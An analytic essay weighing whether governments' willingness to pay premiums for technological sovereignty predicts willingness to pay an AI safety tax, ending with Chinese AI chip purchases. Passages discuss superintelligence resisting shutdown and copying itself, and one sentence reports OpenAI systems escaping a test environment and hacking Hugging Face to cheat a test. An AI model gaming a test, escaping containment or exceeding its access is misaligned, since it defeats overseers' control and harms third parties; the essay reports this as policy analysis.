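# What sovereignty-driven technology sacrifices reveal about willingness to pay a safety tax

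## What a safety tax is and what counts as paying for control

A safety tax, also called an alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. An aligned system is, loosely, one that reliably tries to do what the people responsible for it want. When there is such a tax, someone has to decide whether to accept it.

States and firms have already faced a similar decision when they accepted more expensive or weaker technology to keep it under their own control or jurisdiction. The extra cost or lost performance they accept for that purpose is a sovereignty premium. Actors who accept such a premium for control might make a comparable sacrifice for safety, but few authors have drawn that inference directly. It requires definitions of the safety tax and the sovereignty premium, and a rule for inferring an actor's willingness to pay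 from what it has given up.

### The safety tax and its limits

The first recorded use of "alignment tax" comes from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, which Wiktionary quotes in its *alignment tax* entry. Christiano was referring to the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

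Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put it in terms of time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and one that cuts every corner. He claimed that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore need at least three years if the reckless one needed two, and at least eight if the reckless one needed six. He argued largely by analogy, noting that NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line and guessing that the real safety premium on hospital equipment is over 50%. These are one person's impressions of other industries, and they make a positive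 tax plausible but are little help in estimating its size.

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research circulates, has a broader definition that covers developer time, extra compute and decreased performance as well as money. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximum tax, alignment is functionally impossible, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. *What is an alignment tax?* describes the aligned system in this second case as one that would take forever to develop, need infinite compute or be completely useless. The wiki's contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between the two extremes.

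Whether the tax can fall below zero is disputed. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argued that some alignment techniques make a system more capable. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF made models less toxic and also much more useful, and the leading labs adopted it, probably for the second reason. One commenter thought that raters told to reward only helpfulness, and to ignore harm, would produce a model at least as capable, so the harmlessness part is still a tax. Another pointed out that if a lab knows a cheaper way to raise capability, money spent on alignment is a tax even when it raises capability too. The second point seems right, and it applies to any spending that an actor justifies by its by-products. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which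 concerns AI systems designed to follow the law, treats whether the tax is positive or negative as an open empirical question and calls it an "alignment subsidy" when performance improves.

The size of the tax also depends on what "aligned" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception, in which a system is aligned if it reliably executes the tasks its users give it. Under that conception, aligning a system is the same as making it better at its tasks, so there is hardly any tax. A developer who also wants the system to refuse dangerous requests, or wants humans to be able to inspect and correct it, has a different goal and faces a different tax.

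Christiano distinguished between getting actors to pay the tax and reducing it, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page divides the first response into persuading individual actors and helping groups coordinate so that they pay together. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah read one branch of strategy and policy work as an attempt to improve the ability to pay.

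An actor pays a safety tax when the tax is no larger than its willingness to pay, which is the most it would give up for the benefit. Technical research lowers the tax, while persuasion and coordination raise the willingness to pay. Sovereignty spending, such as on telecom contracts, can only be evidence about willingness to pay, not about how far engineers will lower the tax on alignment.

### Performance, money and time

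A tax of "10%" is ambiguous unless we know what it is 10% of. Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished three ways an AI system can be competitive with its rivals in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can create it as soon, or not much later. An aligned system can fall short in any of these ways, and which shortfall matters depends on the contest.

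Kokotajlo illustrated this with invented scenarios. In one, the first AI system to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A rival project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI systems spread through the world economy over several decades, so arriving late hardly matters, but a lasting disadvantage in price or quality does. The same safety measure could therefore leave a project competitive in one scenario but not in the other.

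Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led alignment work at OpenAI, made a similar division from the developer's side: performance taxes, development taxes (researchers' time, compute, pay for human raters) and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance as money. Suppose alignment lowers a model's score on some task, and the model needs T% more computing at the time of use to win the score back. Then the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 times the original compute, which is a tax of 30%. (Leike's post has 40%, which leaves out that those tasks already cost one answer each.)

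How much tax an actor can bear depends on its position as well as its values. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. For AI systems that do alignment research, and so have no customers to lose, he thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which is unpleasant but affordable. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that firms that suffered a public failure probably wish they had paid for precautions, but that beforehand the danger of losing to a faster rival and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary are more vivid to them.

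The tax also need not stay constant. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats it as a function of how capable the technology is, with a 10% tax meaning that developers spend a tenth as much on safety as on capability. Some safety problems are "once-and-done", like noisy signals, which error-correcting codes can handle at almost no further cost once developed. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where each advance opens new routes of attack. Coordination is likely to be hardest when the tax peaks, which Cotton-Barratt expects to happen for AI when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, what developers pay today, which is close to zero for large models by some early measurements, is weak evidence of what they would pay then. Sovereignty premiums can also be one-off or ongoing. Replacing a telecom network is mostly a one-off expense, while a more expensive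 cloud contract adds to costs every year.

### Sovereignty and four families of cases

"Sovereignty" is a looser word than "alignment". In Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), Pava, Meinhardt and colleagues distinguish "harder" notions, in which a country builds its whole AI supply chain from domestic parts, from "softer" ones, in which a government keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage over technology it still buys abroad. They judge the hard version too costly for most countries. Companies usually use the word for operational control, which means running AI on their own premises, avoiding dependence on one vendor and keeping hold of their data and models. All these uses involve a wish to keep a technology under one's own control or jurisdiction, which is the sense that matters for the comparison with safety.

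Four families of cases supply most of the record:

- Chinese firms and agencies have bought domestic AI chips in place of more capable American ones.
- Several governments have made telecom operators remove equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies that they class as high-risk vendors, meaning suppliers open to pressure from a foreign state.
- European public bodies and firms have moved some of their computing to sovereign clouds, services designed to limit foreign legal access, foreign control or foreign shutdown.
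- Many countries have adopted data localization, a rule that organisations store or process certain data inside the territory.

All of these offer something besides control. The Stanford researchers list national security, economic competitiveness, regulatory oversight and cultural fit among the goals that governments pursue in the name of AI sovereignty. The United Kingdom's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit is meant to serve both domestic growth and national security. Nobody can tell from that figure how much ministers would have spent for security if the unit brought no growth. Gains other than control are side benefits, and any estimate of what control is worth has to subtract them.

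### What a payment reveals

The subtraction uses a method from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they choose, without asking them. A buyer who could have had either of two things and took the first has revealed a preference for it.

Let C be the premium, that is, the extra cost of the controlled option over the best alternative, with any lost performance converted into money. Let V be what control is worth to the buyer and S what the side benefits are worth. A buyer who knows these values and pays anyway must think the package worth its price:

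$$V + S \ge C, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad V \ge C - S.$$

Suppose a government pays 130 for a domestic service when an equally good foreign one costs 100, and that it values the domestic jobs at 20. The jobs account for 20 of the 30 premium, so the purchase shows that control is worth at least 10 to the government. A headline about the contract would probably suggest 30, which wrongly counts the whole premium as payment for control.

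The result is a floor, so the true value of control might be 10 or 1,000. A refusal would supply a ceiling. If the same government turned down the domestic service at 150, then control and jobs together were worth no more than 50 to it, and control alone no more than 30. The evidence consists mostly of floors because refusals are reported less often than purchases.

The floor also depends on S, which outsiders have to estimate. If the jobs are worth only 5 to the government, the floor under V rises to 25. If they are worth 35, C − S is −5 and we can't infer anything about control from the purchase, because the government would have bought the domestic service for the jobs alone. This matters a good deal for industrial policy, because ministers have reason to praise both the jobs and the security but not to price them separately.

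The same inequality holds for a developer that pays a safety tax, where V is now the value of alignment and S is the value of whatever else the safety work brings, such as a more pleasant product or fewer lawsuits. For RLHF, S may well exceed C, so its wide adoption is weak evidence of how much labs would give up for safety. Inferring a minimum value for alignment from a minimum value for control also requires a further premise about how the two goods resemble each other. Finally, the method assumes stable preferences, but a government that paid for control in a year of diplomatic crisis has revealed only what it wanted that year.

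### Three checks on each case

The inequality holds only if the payer really had a choice, really bore the cost and really paid.

A chosen sacrifice is a cost that an actor accepts while a better or cheaper option is still available. A forced substitution is a switch to a worse option because someone has cut off the better one. If the foreign supplier in the example stops selling, the government pays 130 because the alternative is no service at all. Its purchase then shows that it needs the service, but not whether it would pay extra for control. Mixed cases are common, since a buyer may leave a supplier early because it expects to lose access later. That buyer still has a choice, and it is paying for protection against being cut off.

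**Who bore the cost?** A ministry that orders private operators to spend 30 has spent little of its own money. If it refunds 12, its budget shows only that control and side benefits together were worth at least 12 to it. If it valued the jobs created at 20, the refund no longer sets a positive lower bound on V. The ministry may also face anger from operators, or from voters whose phone bills rise, but those burdens need separate evidence. The operators' spending of 30 shows only that they preferred compliance to the penalty, not that they valued control.

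Strategies, pledges and budget headlines are weak evidence of willingness to pay, because they are easy to issue and governments sometimes postpone or shrink what they announce. Final bills can overstate willingness to pay if they include overruns. If a government chose a domestic service that it believed would cost 115 over an alternative at 100, it showed that it would pay a premium of 15, even if the final bill was 130. Only a decision to continue after learning the true price would show that it would pay 30. Like a government pledge, an AI company's promise to hold back a model until its safety tests are complete is only an announcement until the company delays a model that was otherwise ready.

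## Three readings of what sovereignty spending shows

Suppose a government had a real choice, bore the cost itself and did pay extra to keep a technology under its own control. People can still disagree about what that implies for a safety tax. There are three main readings:

- Affordability: states pay heavily once control is at stake, so they would also accept a moderate safety tax.
- Rivalry: states pay for an advantage over one another, so their spending is a poor guide to what they would pay for safety, and it may even make safety harder to pay for.
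- Conditions: states pay when they can name the threat, have a usable substitute and can keep the scope narrow. Otherwise they refuse.

All three readings are partly reconstructions. Politicians who want to ban superintelligence have defended the main premise of the affordability reading, critics of AI sovereignty and AI racing have defended most of the rivalry reading, and analysts of government purchases have described the conditions. But these writers mostly address other questions, and they don't themselves draw conclusions about a future safety tax from past sovereignty spending.

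### Affordability: losing control of AI as a loss of sovereignty

The case that a safety tax is affordable starts with how common sovereignty spending has become. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted one government-backed sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 by the middle of 2026, spread over 67 countries. Countries with such projects account for 90% of world GDP outside the United States and China. CNAS describes many of the projects that build AI models as "accepting diminished capability for domestic control". With "alignment" in place of "domestic control", this would be a fair description of paying a safety tax.

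Some British politicians think the two kinds of control are closely related. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that "true AI sovereignty involves ensuring that humanity remains in control of AI". Browne uses "superintelligent AI" to mean systems vastly more capable than humans in every domain and able to evade human control. He contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which are instruments that can't improve themselves, copy themselves or resist being switched off. In his view, a superintelligent system could do all three, so a state that built one would be handing control to the system itself. He concludes that such a system would strip every state of its sovereignty, including the state that built it.

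Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made a similar argument when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, in September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he told parliament that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", and that a "truly sovereign" UK could not allow anyone to develop it. The bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Offenders would face fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a global ban.

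Sobel's phrase is close to how governments talk about high-risk vendors such as Huawei, except that this intruder has no state behind it. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, raised the two dangers together in a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that AI becomes unsafe when it is part of infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit", and then warned that growing reliance on foreign-owned technology would leave Britain unable to act as a sovereign state.

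Browne and Sobel rest their case on the danger of superintelligence, and neither argues from what Britain has already spent on telecom networks or cloud services. If they did, the argument might go like this:

1. Governments have accepted large costs to stop foreign states from gaining control over their networks, data and computing, often before anyone had proved that harm was occurring.
2. An AI system that escaped human control would take away more control than a foreign supplier could. A government can fine a supplier, sue it or replace it, but it may have no way to do any of these to a system that resists shutdown.
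3. A moderate safety tax is no larger, compared with what is at stake, than the premiums governments have already accepted.
4. So a government that values control consistently would pay the tax.

This argument does answer a common objection to safety taxes, that no state will ever accept weaker technology in a field where it has competitors. If states chose even a few of the sacrifices, that objection is false as a general claim. But the argument fits the politicians' own proposals only loosely, because Browne and Sobel want a ban, which would forgo all the benefits of superintelligence at least until someone can show that it is safe. Anyone who would accept a ban should also accept a 10% loss that removes the same danger, but most governments have not accepted the ban.

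The weak step is the second one, because it compares the size of two losses and ignores how likely ministers think they are. Let L be the loss that a precaution guards against, and q the amount by which ministers think the precaution lowers its probability. The precaution is then worth about

$$V = qL.$$

Suppose ministers think that replacing a foreign supplier would cut the chance of a loss of 100 from 20% to 5%. Then q is 0.15 and the replacement is worth 15 to them. Suppose they also think that losing control of an AI system would be a loss of 1,000, but that a safety measure would only cut its chance from 1% to 0.5%. That measure is worth 5 to them. It would be consistent for them to pay three times as much to guard against the smaller loss.

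So the affordability reading needs ministers to take the danger seriously as well as to value control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a game-theoretic model in which a pause becomes a state's best choice once it believes that losing control would be bad enough. There are some signs that Britain is taking the danger more seriously. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing. More than 125 lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, Fortune (2026) reported. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel cited a real incident in which OpenAI systems looking for a way to cheat on a test escaped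 the test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the information they needed.

These are signs of concern, not payments. The 125 lawmakers are a small minority of the two houses, and bills like Sobel's rarely become law.

Another problem is that people can use sovereignty as a reason to refuse a safety tax. In a Lords debate later the same month, a government spokesperson said that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depend on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", and cited the sovereign AI unit (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Tony Blair, the former prime minister, goes further in his foreword to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from his institute (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). He writes that failing to access and apply the best AI systems "is itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today", because countries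 without them will come to depend on countries that have them.

If that is right, a safety tax that weakens or delays a country's AI has a drawback for sovereignty as well as a benefit. Browne would reply that there is no sovereignty to protect once nobody controls the AI. That reply works for systems that really might escape control, but it doesn't help a minister decide what to do about a system that is probably controllable and that a rival will have six months earlier.

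### Rivalry: paying for an advantage

Governments that spend on sovereign AI mostly don't mention anything like alignment as a goal. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) surveyed early projects and found four stated goals for national AI models: protecting national languages, protecting national cultures, insuring against being cut off from foreign models, and growing the economy. Governments that built computing infrastructure also wanted to decide who could use it. Very few mentioned defence or national security, though Chavez suspected these were background considerations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models how sovereignty affects national power, likewise supposes that nations might want sovereignty because they expect a stronger economy, a competitive advantage and more power.

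Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, reached a more direct conclusion after a workshop in June 2026. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, many middle powers and emerging economies worry about dependence, foreign firms extracting value, concentrated markets and political subordination. Cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents have not been central to their sovereignty debates, because governments tend to see these dangers as remote, or as less pressing than economic problems and access to the technology.

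An event that same month suggests how strong this tendency is. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order reportedly cut off even the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* in the newsletter consensusdrift. The episode drew attention to the models' dangerous capabilities, but Stanford FSI found that the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch", rather than demand for more safety work. That alarm strengthened the case for sovereign AI.

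The Stanford memo summarises what experts said at a workshop and isn't a survey of governments, but it fits the goals governments have stated. If it is right, most of the money has gone on side benefits and protection from other states, so we learn little from the spending about what anyone would pay for alignment. This is the modest version of the rivalry reading.

A stronger version is that sovereign AI programmes make a safety tax less likely, because they intensify racing. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, gives the fullest account of how this might happen, focusing on strong AI sovereignty, the all-domestic version. A government that wants it will tend to justify it by national security, then channel AI development through approved institutions with security clearances. The huge cost of chips and data centres also favours large bodies with state backing, and military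 projects get more of the attention and money. Other countries respond in kind. "As more nations adopt defensive AI sovereignty postures, international cooperation diminishes", Frazier writes, and each country ends up in the hostile environment it feared.

Frazier's best example is the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety protocols and shared rules. In Paris, French officials spent much of the summit promoting Mistral, the leading French AI company, and President Macron courted investors with a promise to "simplify" EU regulation. This is only one summit, and the hosts may have had other reasons, but it does show a government giving less attention to safety while promoting a national champion.

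Some evidence also suggests that countries respond to each other's protectionism. Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* cites a British government study in which firms worried that American trade policy could affect their access to cloud services or the prices they pay. Some of those firms wanted the UK to develop sovereign AI for that reason. Aaronson's *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) describes how governments try to benefit their own nation at the expense of the rest by shutting foreign firms out of subsidised computing, requiring local content in AI supply chains, or restricting exports of advanced chips. Aaronson worries that such policies reduce trust between nations over time, and countries that don't trust each other are unlikely to agree to pay a safety tax together.

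The last step in the argument is that rivalry reduces safety. This claim comes from writers on AI racing, who are mostly thinking about the United States and China. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose the view that powerful nations should race their competitors to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. They argue that a race would make technical safety research less likely to succeed, that winning might not let the winner dominate the losers, and that cooperation offers most of the benefits at much lower risk.

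Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three dangers of an AI race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The first is that a rival might win. The second is that the race might start a war, because it speeds up automated warfare and makes the balance of power hard to judge. The third, which earlier arms races did not have, is that everyone might lose control of the technology, since each side has a reason to skimp on safety and regulation. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American attempt to get there first could provoke China into racing.

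*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for what happens to safety rules in such a contest. Every major power says it supports responsible AI, but while they all see AI as an arms race, they delay or weaken any rule that would actually constrain them. Governments are giving up safety to gain an advantage, which is the opposite of the sacrifice that proponents of the affordability reading hope for.

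Racing matters even to a government that cares about alignment, because close rivals raise C, the cost of a delay, without reducing V. The same government, with the same views, could therefore accept a six-month delay when its nearest competitor is two years behind and refuse it when the competitor is three months behind.

However, the stronger version of the rivalry reading combines claims about different countries. Writers on racing fear a contest between superpowers, but most sovereign AI programmes belong to countries that are far from competing in it. Infrastructure such as data centres accounted for 80% of the new projects CNAS counted in the first half of 2026. Most model projects that disclose their origins adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually an American one, and CNAS judges that the models countries have trained from scratch all lag far behind the best. A country that adapts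 an American model to its own language is not racing to superintelligence. Aaronson also says most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, and that those that have tend to be wealthy and already strong in AI.

So the argument is much more convincing about the sovereignty policies of the leading powers than about those of the other 60 or so countries. Those countries might even help cooperation. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants Canada to build and regulate AI with like-minded democracies, according to The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*. If a group of middle powers had its own models, it would have less reason to accept whatever safety standards the superpowers chose. Frazier's prediction that sovereignty reduces cooperation would then be wrong, at least among the group's members.

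Critics also complain about duplicated effort. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, warned that countries trying to own every part of their AI technology will "sink billions of dollars in resources to reinvent something that already exists", according to The Tribune's *India crucial tech ally as US cautions nations against expensive AI sovereignty*. Omaar also thinks that countries that each build their own capacity are collectively weaker than if they worked as partners.

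These critics have their own interests. Helberg's government would like other countries to use American technology, and Omaar wants the United States and its partners to outcompete China. The other side has interests too. Christoph (2026) points out in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that Jensen Huang, who has been telling governments since 2024 that every country must own the production of its own intelligence, heads Nvidia, which sells most of the chips they would need.

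Even if the complaint about duplication is correct, it is mostly about waste. It would bear on safety if the money or the engineers would otherwise have gone to alignment research, and none of these critics shows that. The waste does show that governments will accept poor value for money in exchange for control, which, if anything, suggests that a safety tax is affordable.

### Conditions: paying for some kinds of control and not others

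Governments seldom try to buy sovereignty over everything. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the computing becomes more sensitive. For the most sensitive work, the act would in effect exclude non-European providers, raising costs and losing some capability. For the rest, it would mainly require data to stay in Europe. Huynh (2026) writes in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that "Brussels is deciding which sovereignty it will pay for and where."

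Huynh also shows that governments want different things from control. Huynh uses a classification by the political scientist Stephen Krasner to separate freedom from outside interference, the capacity to enforce one's own laws, and control over what crosses the border. The EU is spending mainly on freedom from interference, because American and Chinese laws can compel cloud providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Malaysia would also call its policy sovereignty, but it accepts exposure to both countries' laws for data on its own soil. It hosts data centres from both Amazon and Alibaba so that it can turn to one if the other's government threatens to cut it off.

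Other analysts have found or recommended the same selectiveness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "partial sovereignty". India, for example, wants control over data and language models but relies on American chips and cloud services. Song and colleagues think that countries need some domestic computing for critical uses such as health care and national security, but that people often overstate the amount needed. Brookings, an American think tank, advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses where jurisdiction, security and reliability "matter more than cost".

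None of these papers discusses a safety tax, but their examples suggest three conditions under which a government will make a sacrifice. We can ask what each would mean for alignment.

One condition is that the government can name the threat. The EU can point to the American and Chinese laws it worries about, and governments that removed Huawei equipment could name a company and the state that might put pressure on it. MI5, in its warning about autonomous systems, named a kind of danger but no particular system or date. Stanford FSI expects this could change if powerful models become widely available and cause serious harm across borders, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure. Governments might then see safety as a matter of national interest, much as they now see dependence.

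A second condition is a usable substitute. Where Europe has no credible alternative at commercial scale, Huynh expects American and Chinese companies to keep dominating the less sensitive part of the cloud market. CSET observes that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about controlling it. According to the Stanford memo, the viability of national projects may depend on which uses need only "good enough" AI. The equivalent for alignment is an aligned system that does nearly everything the unaligned one does. If the only safe option is to have no system, we should expect many more actors to refuse it.

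The third is narrow scope, which keeps the total cost down even when the premium is high. Suppose a government spends 1,000 a year on computing and the sovereign version costs 30% more. Moving everything would cost an extra 300 a year, while moving only the most sensitive tenth would cost an extra 30. A finance ministry may well refuse to pay the extra 300 but hardly notice the extra 30.

Applied to safety, these conditions predict that governments will accept a specific precaution against a specific danger, in a limited set of systems, when the remaining systems still work well. They also predict that governments will reject an open-ended slowdown justified by a danger nobody has yet seen. This prediction is more useful than those of the other two readings because it shows when each of them should be right.

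But this reading could become impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that the threat was clear enough whenever a government pays and not clear enough whenever one refuses. To avoid this, someone has to judge whether the conditions held using only what was known before the decision.

The conditions may also be excuses for spending rather than causes of it. A government that wants to support its own industry has a reason to find a threat and name it. Britain's computing strategy lists security, resilience, jobs and growth as reasons for domestic infrastructure, and Omaar regards the whole list as protectionism. If Omaar is right, governments often name a threat after they have decided to spend, and naming the threat from AI more clearly would not by itself produce any funding.

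Finally, it may not be possible to limit alignment work to a government's most sensitive systems. A government can move its most sensitive tenth of computing to a domestic cloud and leave the rest where it is, but an uncontrolled AI system could do harm from a data centre that nobody had classed as sensitive. Some precautions, like stricter rules for AI in power grids, are easy to limit. It is harder to limit the work of giving a general-purpose model the right goals, because developers train the model once and then sell it for every use. If alignment can't be limited, narrow sovereignty purchases would be evidence about willingness to pay for the cheaper safety measures, and much weaker evidence about the expensive ones.

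### Where the readings part

The three readings disagree on six points. Whether the sacrifices were chosen, who paid and how much are mostly questions of fact about each case, but the readings depend on different answers. The affordability reading requires that governments chose to make large payments and bore them themselves. The rivalry reading is consistent with large payments as long as governments made them to get ahead of rivals or to help domestic industry. If willingness to pay depends on the conditions, the size of the payment should vary a good deal with the threat, the substitute and the scope.

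What the money bought is harder to establish. Christoph gives the example of JSR, a Japanese maker of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories need. A state-backed fund bought the company for $6 billion in 2024. But Japan had already restricted photoresist exports in 2019, which pushed South Korea to find other suppliers. Christoph concludes that ownership added little to the control Japan already had. By May 2026, the fund was reportedly considering a sale. Commercial sovereignty products may have similar limits. Stanford HAI surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as AI sovereignty, and found that these products can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependencies.

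A disappointing purchase can still reveal willingness to pay, because that willingness depends on what the buyer expected to get. But it is a warning for anyone who hopes governments will pay for alignment. If ministers will pay for something that only looks like control, they may also pay for something that only looks like safety, and they would find it even harder to tell apparent safety from real safety.

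It is also unclear whether the motive carries over from foreign states to AI systems. Browne and Sobel believe it should, but the Stanford memo suggests that it hasn't yet in many countries.

Finally, a government that moves its records to a domestic cloud protects mainly itself, but a state that pays for alignment also protects rivals who paid nothing. This is because, as Roussel and colleagues emphasise, an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the developer and its rival alike. Browne regards this shared interest as a good basis for agreement, and Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, wants countries to manage advanced AI as a global public good. On the rivalry reading, the same shared interest is a reason to expect each state to wait for somebody else to pay.

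| Disputed point | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|
| Were the sacrifices chosen? | Whether buyers turned down the better or cheaper product while they could still get it |
| Who paid? | Accounts that divide the bill between the state that made the decision, the firms that obeyed and their customers |
| How much did they pay? | The price and performance of both options when the buyer decided, along with offers that it refused as too expensive |
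| What did the money buy? | Whether foreign access, foreign power to shut the service down or dependence on one supplier fell afterwards |
| Does the motive carry over to AI? | Cases in which a government accepted a worse or later AI system because it feared the system, and not a foreign supplier |
| Do shared benefits attract payment? | Costs that a state accepted without a matching promise from rivals who would benefit too |

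## Chinese AI chips: was the sacrifice chosen or forced?

Chinese AI companies now run many of their models on domestic chips, chiefly from Huawei, while still trying to buy as many chips as they can from Nvidia, the American market leader. Many of the domestic purchases were forced, because for years the United States blocked sales of the best chips to China. If the companies had chosen to give up better chips to keep control of their technology, the sacrifice would have counted as a very large sovereignty premium.

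In 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with capabilities that Chinese chips still lack. Beijing then let in only a small number. For much of 2026, the Chinese government was turning down a better product that it could have had, so this part of the sacrifice looks chosen, although most of the companies that had to do without the chips wanted them.

### How the restrictions changed sides

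In 2019 the United States stopped Huawei from buying some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, and it later extended the ban to China in general, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Since 2022, export controls have targeted Nvidia's advanced chips. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that he has also said the controls reduced Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chips to effectively nothing.

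Huang wanted to sell more chips to China, so he had a reason to stress how much damage the controls had done. Estimates from Bernstein, a brokerage, and TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, are less dramatic. ABC News cites Bernstein's figures, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's.

| Share of the Chinese market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
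|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AI chips (Bernstein) | about 40% | about 8% |
| Huawei, AI chips (Bernstein) | about 40% | about 50% |
| All foreign suppliers, AI servers (TrendForce) | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers, AI servers (TrendForce) | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, AI servers (TrendForce) | 20% | 23% |

The two firms must be counting different things, because Bernstein gives Nvidia alone a larger share for 2025 than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers. They agree that domestic chips are replacing foreign ones, but we can't tell from market shares who chose this. Nvidia lost most of its original 95% share while Washington was limiting what it could sell, so we can learn little from that part of the fall about how much China values control.

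The later part of the fall is more informative. The Trump administration gave Nvidia permission in 2025 to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, following trade negotiations. By then, ABC News reports, Beijing had already switched to encouraging domestic chips. The policy therefore began when China had little alternative, and the test is whether Beijing kept it once there was one. The sequence in 2026 suggests that it mostly did:

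- In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.
- In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told several firms that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total might be under 200,000, which was less than half of what firms had requested, according to Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*.
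- By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports.
- In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).
- On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping its powerful AI chips to China, a step that AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) took as a bad sign for the licensing agreement between the two governments. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, but its new forecast included no data-centre revenue from China, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

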